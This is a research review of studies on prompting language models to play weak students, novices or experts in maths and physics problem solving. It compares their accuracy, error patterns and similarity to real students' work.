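As a check, three people scored 60 pairs of answers using the same guide as GPT-4o. Their scores had a correlation of 0.77 with GPT-4o's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This shows that GPT-4o applied the guide much as a person would, but the comparison doesn't separate method from tone any better than the guide does.

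### Mistakes on an expert's route

The paper's sample answers show more about how the models solve problems than the score does. They come from the models' own output, lightly edited where necessary. One problem has both a strong-student and a weak-student answer. A man picks 500 lychees, sells half, takes the rest home and eats three-fifths of them with his family. How many remain? The strong student halves 500 to get 250, calculates three-fifths of 250 as 150, and subtracts to get 100. The weak student also halves 500 to get 250, but then calculates a fifth of 250 as 55, multiplies by three to get 165, and subtracts to get 85.

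Both students follow the same plan. The weak one complains about fractions and gets one division wrong, but every later step follows correctly from the wrong result. In another sample, the weak student calculates how much a man saves by cutting his daily coffee spending from $8 to $6. The student first correctly answers $2, then changes it to $3.

Senthil Kumar and colleagues also noticed the opposite pattern, especially in o1. Models often made a mistake, corrected it and reached the right answer. When o1 played the weak student, 37% of its labels in curly brackets marked errors such as miscalculations and misread questions, yet almost none of these errors carried through to the final answer. The researchers suggest that models learn in training to reflect on their mistakes, and that making one on purpose triggers this habit. It is also possible that o1 had already found the answer in its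 hidden working and added mistakes that it was going to fix.

Under either explanation, o1's results fit the restyling account better than the other two models' results do, since its mistakes are part of the performance and don't change the answer. The errors from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o look more staged, since both models' accuracy varied with the wording of the prompt. The labels also suggest staging, because a pupil who believes that 3 + 4 is 8 would not write "miscalculation" next to it.

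Llama 3.1 8B is harder to classify. It got a quarter of the questions wrong without any role, and a small model that writes down a wrong number may continue from it. Some of its extra errors could therefore have begun with a deliberate mistake that led to unintended ones.

REVERSO gives little chance to see whether the method changes, because most grade-school word problems can be solved in only one obvious way. In the paper's main illustration, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The weak student multiplies 3 by 3 to get 9, then multiplies 9 by 5 and gets 44 instead of 45. A pupil who really thought that "three times as old" meant "three years older" would make Shawna 6 and her father 11, and would make the same kind of error whenever the phrase came up. Counting wrong answers doesn't distinguish this misunderstanding from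 the arithmetic slip that produced 44.

### One-line roles on 21 models

The finding that a one-sentence role made no difference comes from a footnote about preliminary tests. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. Li and colleagues tested 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on questions from four exams, including 1,385 maths questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. The weak role was "You are a weak student with low-level math proficiency", and the roles for average and good students were similar. They deliberately gave no more detail, to see how each model understood a weak student.

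On the maths questions, the weak role lowered the scores of 11 models and raised those of the other 10, and the average change was almost zero. GPT-5 went from 92.4% without a role to 91.4% as a weak student, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went from 91.4% to 91.9%. The largest fall was 1.5 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest rise was 2.3 points, for GPT-3.5-turbo. One would expect changes this small and evenly split if the role had no effect on accuracy and the scores varied a little from run to run.

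The study mainly aimed to find out whether models can tell which questions students find hard, because testing new exam questions on students is slow and expensive. Each question had a difficulty level based on real students' results. Li and colleagues used rank correlation to compare these levels with two other rankings. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

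One ranking of question difficulty used the models' own errors, treating the 21 models as a class of students. For SAT maths, its correlation with the real difficulty levels was 0.39. More than half of the questions were each solved by at least nine out of ten models, including about a third of those that students found hardest. So few errors give little information about which questions are difficult.

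For the other ranking, each model saw the question with its correct answer and judged how hard the question was. The correlation for SAT maths averaged 0.41, and the most capable models did not have the highest correlations. GPT-5's was 0.25, while GPT-4o's was 0.55.

Roles affected the models' difficulty ratings more than their accuracy. The one-line weak-student role barely changed whether GPT-5 got questions right, but it made GPT-5 spread its difficulty ratings more widely. This brought the ratings closer to the real ones, though GPT-5 still underestimated how much students would struggle. Averaging each model's ratings over its roles raised the mean correlation for SAT maths from 0.41 to 0.49, and GPT-5's from 0.25 to 0.40. Li and colleagues attribute this to averaging out noise, since any single role was as likely to make the ratings worse as better.

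### Placing models and students on one scale

Researchers need real students' results on the same questions to tell whether a drop in accuracy makes a model as weak as the student it is playing. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) uses 249 maths and 240 reading questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test given to samples of US students in grades 4, 8 and 12. NAEP publishes the percentage of students who chose each answer.

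The study puts students and models on one scale with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

*P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))*

The average student has an ability of 0. If a proportion *p* of students answer a question correctly, its difficulty is approximately *b = ln((1 − p)/p)*. A question that 80% of students get right has a difficulty of about −1.39, and one that 30% get right has a difficulty of about 0.85. A test-taker with an ability of 2 has a 97% chance of getting the easier question right and a 76% chance of getting the harder one right.

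Srivatsa and colleagues estimated each model's ability from its right and wrong answers, then converted it to a percentile. They assumed that students' abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so an ability of 0 is the 50th percentile and an ability of 2 is about the 98th. The percentiles depend on this assumption, so they are rough, but they still show large differences.

The researchers tested 11 models with a plain prompt and with three prompts that asked the model to play an average student in a given grade. The mildest only stated the role. The second also said that the model's reasoning, knowledge and mistakes should suit the grade. The most explicit told the model to decide whether an average student would get the question right, then to answer correctly if so and otherwise to give the wrong answer that such a student would most likely choose.

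These are the maths percentiles of four of the models, before and after they took on the role. A model that imitated the average student perfectly would score at the 50th percentile.

| Model | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 95.1 → 99.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 → 97.6 | 98.9 → 98.0 | 96.1 → 97.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 79.5 → 45.5 |
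| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 96.1 → 30.3 |

When told to act like an average student, o3-mini, a reasoning model, still scored near the top of every grade, and in grade 12 it scored higher than it did without the role. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from near the top to well below average. In fourth-grade reading it fell to the 5th percentile, roughly where random guessing would put it. GPT-3.5-turbo imitated an average student fairly convincingly in grades 4 and 12 but performed like a very weak student in grade 8. Srivatsa and colleagues found no combination of model and prompt that matched the average student across both subjects and all three grades. Two models trained for teaching did no better than the general-purpose ones.

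The most explicit prompt changed the scores most and brought Qwen2.5-7B closest to the average in maths. But it tells the model to predict whether a student will fail and, if so, to choose a wrong answer. A model that follows it makes errors on purpose, and its score depends on how well it predicts students' results. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have predicted that average students would fail far more often than they do.

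### Weak students in 2026

Models have become much better at mathematics since these experiments, and playing a weak student now seems to lower their accuracy less. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini on 379 multiple-choice algebra questions from the SAT. They described five students, from a near-expert to a struggling student with "low mastery of most algebra concepts". Without a role, all three models got every question right. Gemini got 96.8% right as the struggling student, while Claude and GPT-5.4-mini scored between 99.2% and 99.7% in all five roles.

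An and colleagues then tried other prompts on Gemini, using 377 of the questions. When they told it to reason step by step in the role, it scored 100% even as the struggling student. With two worked examples in the prompt, it scored 96.6% as that student. A prompt that gave the student's level on a scale from 1 to 5 worked somewhat better, lowering the score to 89.7%.

They also listed five algebra skills and marked each as mastered, shaky or not learned. Even with this much more detailed description of what the student knew, the struggling student scored 96.8%. Another student in this test had not learned linear equations in one variable and was shaky on everything else. This student's error rate was 0.3 percentage points lower on those equations than on the other questions. It would have been higher if the model had followed the list.

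Gemini scored lowest, at 86.5% for the struggling student, when the prompt used the same list but asked it to predict, as a teacher, what the student would answer. As in the NAEP study, accuracy fell further when the model was asked to predict a student's errors than when it was asked to play the student.

An and colleagues had no data from real students, so they couldn't say what a realistic score would have been. But a student who doesn't know most of algebra would not get 97% on an algebra test with four options per question. The result agrees with Sarapat and colleagues' finding that a model did about as well playing a kindergartener as a teacher. The gap also appears outside mathematics. On a reading test described in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), leading models playing fifth-graders scored close to 98%, while real children averaged 68.7%.

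All three models in the algebra study are their makers' smaller, cheaper versions, and An and colleagues did not try REVERSO's long description on them. A prompt that demands mistakes could still lower the scores of 2026 models, though a plain description of a weak student seems less likely to.

### Ordering mistakes on chosen skills

*Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026) shows how far accuracy can fall when the prompt asks for errors directly. The researchers used 200 multiple-choice maths questions, half for grade 4 and half for grade 5, each testing one skill, such as fractions or measurement. For each simulated student, the prompt listed the kept and forgotten skills and told the model to answer correctly on the kept ones and make consistent mistakes on the forgotten ones. The researchers tested Claude, DeepSeek and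 GPT-4o with every possible combination of kept and forgotten skills, but did not specify the exact model versions.

When the prompt included both instructions and examples of right and wrong answers, Claude's accuracy on the grade 4 skills it was supposed to have forgotten fell to 7.6% of its normal level, while its accuracy on other skills stayed near normal. In grade 5, its accuracy on the forgotten skills fell to 16.2% of normal. DeepSeek and GPT-4o also did worse on the forgotten skills, but their accuracy fell less. GPT-4o still answered 38% of the grade 4 fractions questions correctly when it was supposed to have forgotten fractions.

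Claude got every one of these fractions questions wrong. Each question had four options, so a pupil who guessed would get about a quarter right. A pupil whose wrong rule always led to a wrong option could do worse, but one rule is unlikely to fit all the questions, because they cover a whole area of the curriculum. The simplest explanation is that Claude identified the correct options and avoided them. On this test, the model that followed the instruction most closely probably also relied most on knowledge its student was supposed to lack.

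Instructions alone were not enough to make the model match the intended student. Apartsin and colleagues measured the mismatch between the student's intended scores and the model's actual scores, where 0 is a perfect match and a model that got half the questions right on every skill would score 0.5. The mismatch was 0.08 in grade 4 and 0.12 in grade 5 when the model was given both instructions and examples, and between 0.46 and 0.59 when it was given only one of them.

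These experiments suggest that the length of a description matters less than whether it includes instructions to make mistakes. An and colleagues' list of skills was detailed but left Gemini's accuracy almost unchanged. The prompts that led to large drops in accuracy in REVERSO, the NAEP study and Apartsin and colleagues' test all included instructions to make mistakes or rules for when to make them. However, no study varied length and these instructions separately on the same models. Examples also had opposite effects in different tests. In REVERSO, they made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more accurate as a weak student, but Apartsin and colleagues needed them to get the errors they wanted.

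### When a simulated class predicts real difficulty

Role-play can still produce useful patterns of error. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole classes with ten open models, mostly small or medium-sized, on 631 maths questions from NAEP. Each class was 25% below basic, 35% basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced, with short descriptions of what students at each level can do. The correlation between the shares of simulated and real students who answered each question correctly reached 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

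These figures show that the simulated classes tended to find the same questions hard as real classes did, but not that the simulated students were as weak as real ones. A simulated class that scored 20 percentage points too high on every question would still correlate perfectly with the real class.

Models that were worse at maths made the best predictions. Gemma 2 9B, which solved 72% of the questions without a role, had correlations between 0.61 and 0.74 in the three grades. Qwen2.5-32B solved 93%, and its correlations were between 0.51 and 0.62. A likely reason is that some of a weaker model's errors come from real gaps in its knowledge, and the questions it fails are often hard for students too. The role may then only need to change how often the model fails those questions.

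A weaker model is not necessarily a better stand-in for students, though. Llama 3.1 8B solved 81% of the questions and Gemma 3 27B solved 83%, but Llama's correlation for grade 8 was only 0.44, compared with 0.72 for Gemma. Predictions also improved when the simulated students had a variety of first names instead of identification numbers, although names don't indicate mathematical ability. Acquaye and colleagues do not know why this helped.

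## Student and expert roles on graduate physics problems

Graduate physics problems often allow several routes to the answer, unlike most of REVERSO's word problems. In *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026) gave three such problems to language models, with the models playing a student, an expert or no assigned role. They wanted to find out how physicists should work with AI models, and whether assigning a model a role helps.

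The SCALAR test uses three models: a solver, a critic and a judge. The solver attempts a problem. The critic, which has the reference solution but is told not to reveal it, comments on the attempt, and the solver tries again. The judge scores each attempt out of 100 against the reference solution, and the solver does not receive the scores. A run ends when an attempt passes, when the score stops improving, or when the solver reaches its limit of attempts (four or five, depending on the model).

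Correctness is worth 50 points. Rigour, logical flow, justification, completeness and physical consistency are worth 10 each. To pass, an attempt needs at least 80 points in total, at least 40 for correctness, and a final answer equivalent to the reference.

Each role combines a level of expertise with a style of reasoning. The novice prompt is "You are a graduate student learning QFT, working through problems to build understanding" (QFT is quantum field theory). The expert prompt describes "an expert in theoretical physics with deep knowledge of QFT", and a third option doesn't mention expertise. The style instruction tells the solver to check every algebraic step, rely on physical intuition, or question every assumption. Some roles have no style instruction, so the three expertise options and four style options make 12 roles.

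The critic gave feedback in one of five styles, from gentle to aggressive, making 60 combinations of role and feedback style. Two of the three solvers were versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Niarchos and colleagues ran each of these two five times on every problem with every combination, for a total of 900 runs per solver, or 75 per role. The third solver, Claude Haiku 4.5, had only 434 runs, 300 of them on one problem.

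Two of the problems come from a textbook on quantum field theory, which describes particles as excitations of fields. One is to find the propagator, a function that relates a field's values at two points, when the points are too far apart for light to travel between them in time. The other is to find the average lifetime of a heavy particle that decays into two identical lighter ones. The third, from a string theory textbook, is to work out how various quantities defined on a string's surface transform when the surface's coordinates change.

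### The scores of the twelve roles

When another model, QwQ-32B, judged the runs, the percentage that passed varied a lot with the solver and the problem.

| Solver | Propagator | Lifetime | String theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 64.7 | 90.7 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 69.0 | 54.3 | 34.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.7 | 96.4 | 27.5 |

The role made almost no difference. The 70B solver's average scores ranged from 69.4 to 74.1 across the 12 roles. The p-value was 0.99, which means that if the roles had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large 99% of the time. Expertise had no effect on the 8B solver either. A few other comparisons between its roles looked significant, but not when the researchers used a different measure or judge.

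On the two field theory problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 75.5 with no stated expertise and 74.1 as an expert. Niarchos and colleagues don't give its average as a student, so the evidence about that role comes mainly from their DeepSeek tests, which compared all three levels of expertise. They show the DeepSeek student scores as colours on a grid, and no role stands out across all problems.

The instructions about reasoning style also made little difference to scores. The critic's style had a slightly larger effect on Haiku, whose average scores were lower when the critic was strict or aggressive (p = 0.012). Neither DeepSeek solver showed a reliable effect of the critic's style.

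### Same score, different derivation

As with the sliding block, equal scores can hide different routes, and nobody classified the routes that the solvers took. The propagator problem is an example. Call the distance between the two points *r* and the particle's mass *m*, in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant are 1. One route is to do the integral that defines the propagator. After the angles are integrated out, this leaves an integral over the momentum *p* from zero to infinity:

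*D = (1/4π²r) ∫ p sin(pr) / √(p² + m²) dp = (m/4π²r) K₁(mr)*

Here *K₁* is a modified Bessel function, a standard function that falls off almost exponentially at large distances.

The other route starts from symmetry. The propagator can depend only on *r*, so the field's equation of motion reduces to

*D″ + (3/r)D′ − m²D = 0*.

The solutions that decay at large distances are multiples of *K₁(mr)/r*. At short distances the mass no longer matters and *D* must approach *1/(4π²r²)*. The multiple is therefore *m/4π²*, which gives the same answer as before.

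Both derivations could earn full marks. The second uses a symmetry and a limiting case, as the instruction to rely on physical intuition recommends. The flat scores therefore rule out a large effect on the quality of the solutions, but the roles could still change which method the model uses.

A role could also cause errors that the critic then helps to remove. In the lifetime problem, swapping the two light particles gives the same final state, so a solver has to halve the decay rate to avoid counting each outcome twice. If a solver in the student role omits this step, its lifetime is half as long as it should be, and the judge fails the answer for its wrong numerical factor. But the critic has the correct factor and can point to the missing step. After a round or two of feedback, a solver that started like a student may have the same solution as one that started like an expert. The critic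 might even steer both towards the method in the reference solution.

The scores for the roles average all the attempts in a run, so they would partly hide such a difference. Suppose the student role lowered the solver's first-attempt score by 8 points and the critic's comments eliminated that deficit on later attempts. In a run with four attempts, the average would fall by only 2 points, less than half the gap between the highest and lowest of the 12 roles. First attempts would be a cleaner test because the critic has not yet commented on them. The 70B solver averaged 67.3 on its first attempts and about 81 on its last, but both figures combine all the roles.

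Memorized solutions could also make the student and expert roles look alike. The problems come from well-known textbooks published in 1995 and 1998, and worked solutions may well have been in the models' training data. A solver that has memorized a derivation can reproduce it in any role. The models can't have memorized everything, though, since the 70B solver failed more than half of its runs on the string theory problem.

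The scores also depend on the judge. On the string theory problem, QwQ-32B as judge passed 27.5% of Haiku's runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 3%. Noisy scoring makes small effects harder to find, though a difference between judges doesn't favour any role.

The student role was mild. It describes someone learning the subject, the reader these textbooks were written for, and doesn't mention mistakes or missing knowledge. With a tutor who has the answer, such a student could eventually do as well as an expert on many of these problems. Niarchos and colleagues kept the transcripts, so a follow-up study wouldn't need to run the models again. It could score the first attempts for each role and have physicists who don't know the role classify the solution routes.

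### How a teacher role raised scores in 2023

The idea that a role can improve a model's reasoning became popular with an earlier generation of models. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 12 sets of reasoning problems. Before each question, they told the model that it was, for example, an excellent maths teacher who always teaches students correctly, and included a reply in which the model accepted the role.

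The model did better with such roles than with a plain prompt on 10 of the 12 sets. Its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% when it had to join the last letters of several names.

The letter task suggests that much of the improvement came from working step by step. With the plain prompt, the model answered straight away, giving, for example, "saznln" for four names whose last letters spell "sann". In the teacher role, it went through the names one by one, wrote down each last letter and then joined them. Kong and colleagues conclude that the role works as an indirect instruction to reason step by step. In a sense the role changed the model's method from guessing to following a procedure, but that procedure has little to do with being a teacher. The direct instruction "Let's think step by step" also raised accuracy on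 this task, to 53.2%, and it helped more than the role did on two other tasks where the plain prompt produced no working.

Visible working doesn't explain all of the gain from roles. On AQuA, the teacher role helped even though the model already wrote out its steps without a role, and telling it to think step by step made almost no difference. Part of this gain may come from the choice of wording. A simple "you are a math teacher" scored 57.1%, and the researchers reached 63.8% by trying longer versions on the same questions. Adding a sentence about exploring the wonders of mathematics produced the last improvement, from 61.4% to 63.8%, which is about six more correct answers out of 254.

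Kong and colleagues also compared roles with different levels of skill on AQuA and on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 arithmetic word problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Maths teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |
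| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Maths rookie | 45.3 | 72.9 |

The police officer role worked as well as the mathematician role on SVAMP and almost as well on AQuA. Much of the benefit therefore came from assigning any role, or from the longer prompt and the friendly exchange before the question. Kong and colleagues found on the letter task that a reply about the task helped more than a longer but generic one, so length alone does not explain the benefit.

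The two novice roles scored below the plain prompt, but both prompts called for errors. The rookie's prompt said "you always make mistakes in math problems", and the reply that followed included a promise of silly mistakes and misunderstandings. As with REVERSO's weak student, a novice prompt that didn't call for errors might not have had the same effect.

### Expert roles on newer models

The gains from the teacher role do not carry over reliably to other models. *Persona Switch* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2026) tested Kong and colleagues' role prompts on three small Llama and Gemma models. Across five sets of reasoning problems, the roles lowered each model's average accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. On AQuA, where the teacher role had raised GPT-3.5's score by about 10 points, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by about 10. The same model gained more than 12 points on a task that involves tracking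 swapped objects.

Kim and colleagues found that the model solved some questions only with the role and others only with the plain prompt. They therefore had the model write each step of a solution twice, once with the role and once without, and kept the version in which it was more confident. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average to 74.5%, compared with 69.7% for the plain prompt and 67.6% for the role. But choosing between the two versions at random gave 71.5%, also higher than either prompt alone. The benefit may come from mixing two different prompts, and two plain prompts with different wording might work just as well.

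Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, propose a general explanation for such mixed results: expert roles help with what models learn in post-training, such as format, tone and refusing harmful requests, but interfere with recalling knowledge from pretraining. On the MMLU exam questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest expert descriptions, and to 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a small model without a role correctly calculated that the probability of two dice totalling at least 3 is 35/36. When it was given the role of a maths expert, its answer gave nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

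The explanation fits some of their results better than others. On open-ended questions scored by a model judge, expert roles lowered scores in maths and coding but raised them in reasoning and in science and engineering, which also require knowledge. Some of the losses in accuracy may not involve knowledge. With matching expert roles, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the social science part of MMLU dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the role probably disrupted how the model gave its answers.

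Hu and colleagues also tested two models of 7 and 8 billion weights trained on DeepSeek-R1's written-out reasoning. The choice of role hardly affected these models' scores. On the open-ended questions, all 12 roles, even those unrelated to the subject, raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science. On MMLU, one model's score fell from 52.6% without a role to 34.4% with experts matched to the subject and 35.1% on average across all roles. SCALAR's DeepSeek solvers are also versions of R1, and their scores did not depend on the role's level of expertise either. But solvers with no stated expertise did about as well as those with a stated level, so SCALAR did not show the large effects of having any role that Hu and colleagues found.

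Some earlier evidence on physics comes from non-reasoning models. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks, including 1,299 physics questions. Depending on the model and the type of expert, expert roles helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On physics and engineering, however, they made no difference or lowered accuracy.

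### What expert roles change in open-ended answers

Roles have clearer effects when a question has no single correct answer. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions, with no role or with one of several kinds of expert prompt. Another model scored the answers out of 5. Telling GPT-4o mini that it was an expert in the field raised the depth of its answers from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered their clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. More specific expert roles made both changes larger. The prompt with no role had the best overall score on science questions and on questions that asked the model to explain a concept.

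Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found a similar trade-off with tasks that real users had given to chatbots along with a role. Roles raised the score for expert depth by 18 to 20 percentage points in four Qwen models and by about 8 in GPT-5.4, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In all eight models studied, the share of answers that followed every exact instruction, such as a word limit or a required phrase, fell by 17 to 30 points.

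One of their examples comes close to a change of method. A user asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model suggested a standard prediction program and a simulation of early antibiotic treatment. When the request included "as a data scientist", the model used a technique that creates artificial examples of the rare septic patients, and another that shows doctors why the program flagged a patient. It also gave different rules for brain and spinal injuries, because the large amounts of fluid that doctors normally give for sepsis can make the brain swell.

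The two plans differ in method as well as wording. This is a single example that Ji and colleagues picked out, but it suggests that a role can affect the method when the task leaves room for a choice. The user hadn't asked for specific techniques, but a data scientist's role suggests particular ones. The SCALAR problems leave less room because they have fixed answers and the critic works from a reference solution. The data scientist's role also adds techniques to the answer, while a novice's role would have to make the model leave out techniques it would otherwise use, which the experiment did not test.

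### Why expert gains and novice losses can differ

Expert and novice roles need not have equal and opposite effects on a model's accuracy. A prompt cannot give a model knowledge that is missing from its weights, so an expert role can help only if the model has useful knowledge or habits that it doesn't already use. Lu and colleagues found that the default character of the models they studied was already close to roles like consultant and reviewer, so a further push towards expertise may change little. In SCALAR, the expert role did not help, even though the 70B solver failed about a third of its runs and so had room to improve.

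A novice role has much more room to lower accuracy than an expert role has to raise it, because a model can always turn a correct answer into a wrong one. But a novice prompt that doesn't ask for mistakes often fails to lower accuracy much. The expert and novice prompts in an experiment may therefore work in different ways. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the teacher prompt raised accuracy at least partly because it led the model to write out better steps, while the rookie prompt told the model to get things wrong.

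The size of a gain or loss also depends on the baseline. Compared with no role, the maths teacher role raised accuracy on AQuA by 10.3 points and the rookie role lowered it by 8.2. Compared with the four roles unrelated to mathematics, which averaged 57.9%, the teacher role raised accuracy by only about 6 points and the rookie role lowered it by more than 12. On SVAMP, the same comparison gives a gain of about 4 points and a loss of about 7. If having any role changes the model's accuracy, an unrelated role is the better baseline for measuring the effect of skill.

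Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models six roles, from an uneducated person to someone with a graduate-level education, without asking for mistakes. Each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, or about 3.5 points over the five steps, although the graduate role did not follow the trend. They also gave the models names and favourite colours, which should not affect accuracy. In the worst case, these details lowered it by almost 30 points. A drop of a few points under a novice prompt therefore means little until researchers have also measured the drop caused by an irrelevant detail, such as a name.

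## How a prompted novice's steps compare with real students' steps

Some researchers have compared what a model writes in a student's role with what real students say or write on the same problems. Borchers and colleagues did this step by step in chemistry. They used recordings of nine undergraduates and one graduate student thinking aloud while solving problems in stoichiometry, the calculation of how much of each substance a reaction uses or produces. The students worked in tutoring software with a separate box for each part of a calculation, such as the unit in a numerator, and hints on request. The data contain 630 spoken remarks, each followed by a step that the software marked right or wrong.

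The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and produce only the next remark. In the simple condition, the model saw only what the student had just said. In the extended condition, it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries, the box the student was using and the software's feedback. The researchers then compared the model's remark with what the student said next.

### How close the remarks were

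To compare two remarks, Borchers and colleagues used text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

*similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)*

The top of the fraction is the sum of the lists' entry-by-entry products, and the bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors. The similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 for the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). Texts with much the same content score close to 1, and unrelated texts score around 0.

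The model's remarks had an average similarity to the students' remarks of 0.16 with the simple context and 0.19 with the extended one. Both values are low, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two students' remarks would be at the same step. Many of the students' remarks were only a few words long, and two students could easily say different things while doing the same calculation.

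The researchers also measured how similar each remark was to the context before it, a comparison that doesn't require the model to guess a student's words. The model's remarks were more similar to the context than the students' were, by 0.22 with the simple context and 0.44 with the extended one. They were also much longer, with longer sentences. Borchers and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is too coherent for a novice, and that extra context makes this worse. But the extended context included the problem statement, so part of the larger gap may come from the model merely restating the problem.

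### What the model did with "Two atoms"

One of the problems relates an amount of glucose, C₆H₁₂O₆, to an amount of hydrogen gas, H₂. At one point a student said only "Two atoms", perhaps thinking of the two atoms in a hydrogen molecule. The model's next remark began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step". The model then reconstructed the problem from the chemical formulas and solved it completely.

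Something similar happened after the student decided to ask for help ("Let's get the second hint"). The model continued with a full solution that made the hint unnecessary. In that solution, each mole of glucose (a mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules) produces six moles of hydrogen, so the student should divide the moles of hydrogen by six. For 3 moles of hydrogen, that gives 0.5 moles of glucose.

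These examples show a difference in method as well as tone, because the order and size of steps are part of a method. A student who reads off one number, fills in a box and then looks for the next one works differently from a solver who has planned the whole solution. In the second example, the student also relied on a hint where the model relied on its own knowledge.

The examples don't show that the model used a different principle from the students. The software's boxes already guide students through a particular way of setting up the calculation, so the students may have divided by six as well. The instruction to "think aloud" may also have led the model to explain. The prompt was deliberately minimal and did not describe how novices talk or what they get wrong. A longer prompt might have produced shorter, more hesitant remarks, but that alone would not show that the model had stopped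 planning ahead.

### Predicting where students fail

Borchers and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that the student would get the next step right. The students got about 36% of steps right. The model's average prediction was 69% with the simple context and 83% with the extended one, which is 32.5 and 46.8 percentage points too high. When it had to answer yes or no instead, it predicted success on 42% and 56% of steps, so the overestimate depended a good deal on the form of the question.

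The model was also poor at telling easy steps from hard ones. Given one step that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, it would rate the first as more likely to succeed only 53% of the time with the simple context and 57% with the extended one, compared with 50% by chance. An older open model, WizardLM-2-7B, overestimated the students even more.

In this task, the model predicts a student's performance rather than playing the student. Still, a model that can't predict which steps students will find hard has little basis for placing a novice's mistakes where real students would make them.

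### What embeddings pick up

A low similarity score can come from different wording, a different method or both. In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) took 992 handwritten solutions from a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich, converted them to text in five ways and tried nine kinds of embedding. Solutions with similar embeddings tended to have similar grades, but the relationship was modest in every version.

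An additional experiment with synthetic solutions suggested a reason. The embeddings responded strongly to surface features, and Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer compare them to novices sorting physics problems. The undergraduates studied by Chi and colleagues, for example, grouped two problems about rotating discs together. Similarly, for a problem about a sliding block, an embedding might place a confidently worded solution using forces closer to a confidently worded solution using energy than to a hesitantly worded solution using forces.

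The think-aloud study has two other limits. All 630 remarks come from ten people, about 63 each, so they are far from 630 independent samples of how novices reason. The researchers also did not run the model without the novice role, so the results show that GPT-4.1 playing a novice doesn't sound or proceed much like these students, but not whether the role made it slightly more like them, less like them or had no effect. Because the recordings and code are public, someone could run the same 630 contexts with a neutral prompt at little cost.

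### Whole solutions to exam problems

Written exams show more of a solver's steps than single remarks do. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. They also generated 224 answers with seven small language models. The prompt began "You are a high school student in a mathematics class" and told the model to think first and then solve the problem step by step, but it didn't ask for mistakes. People graded both sets in the same way, and the spread of grades was similar, with 30% of the students' answers and 25% of the models' earning more than four-fifths of the marks.

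Mao and colleagues chose weak models and varied the randomness of their output to get a range of ability, so the models would probably have made many of the errors without being told to act like novices. The similar grades are therefore not evidence that the role worked.

The students' answers show how much their ways of solving a problem can vary. In one problem, students had to find the value of *t* that makes a sequence geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. The sequence starts with *a₁ = t*, and each later term is given by *aₙ₊₁ = 3Sₙ + 1*, where *Sₙ* is the sum of the first *n* terms.

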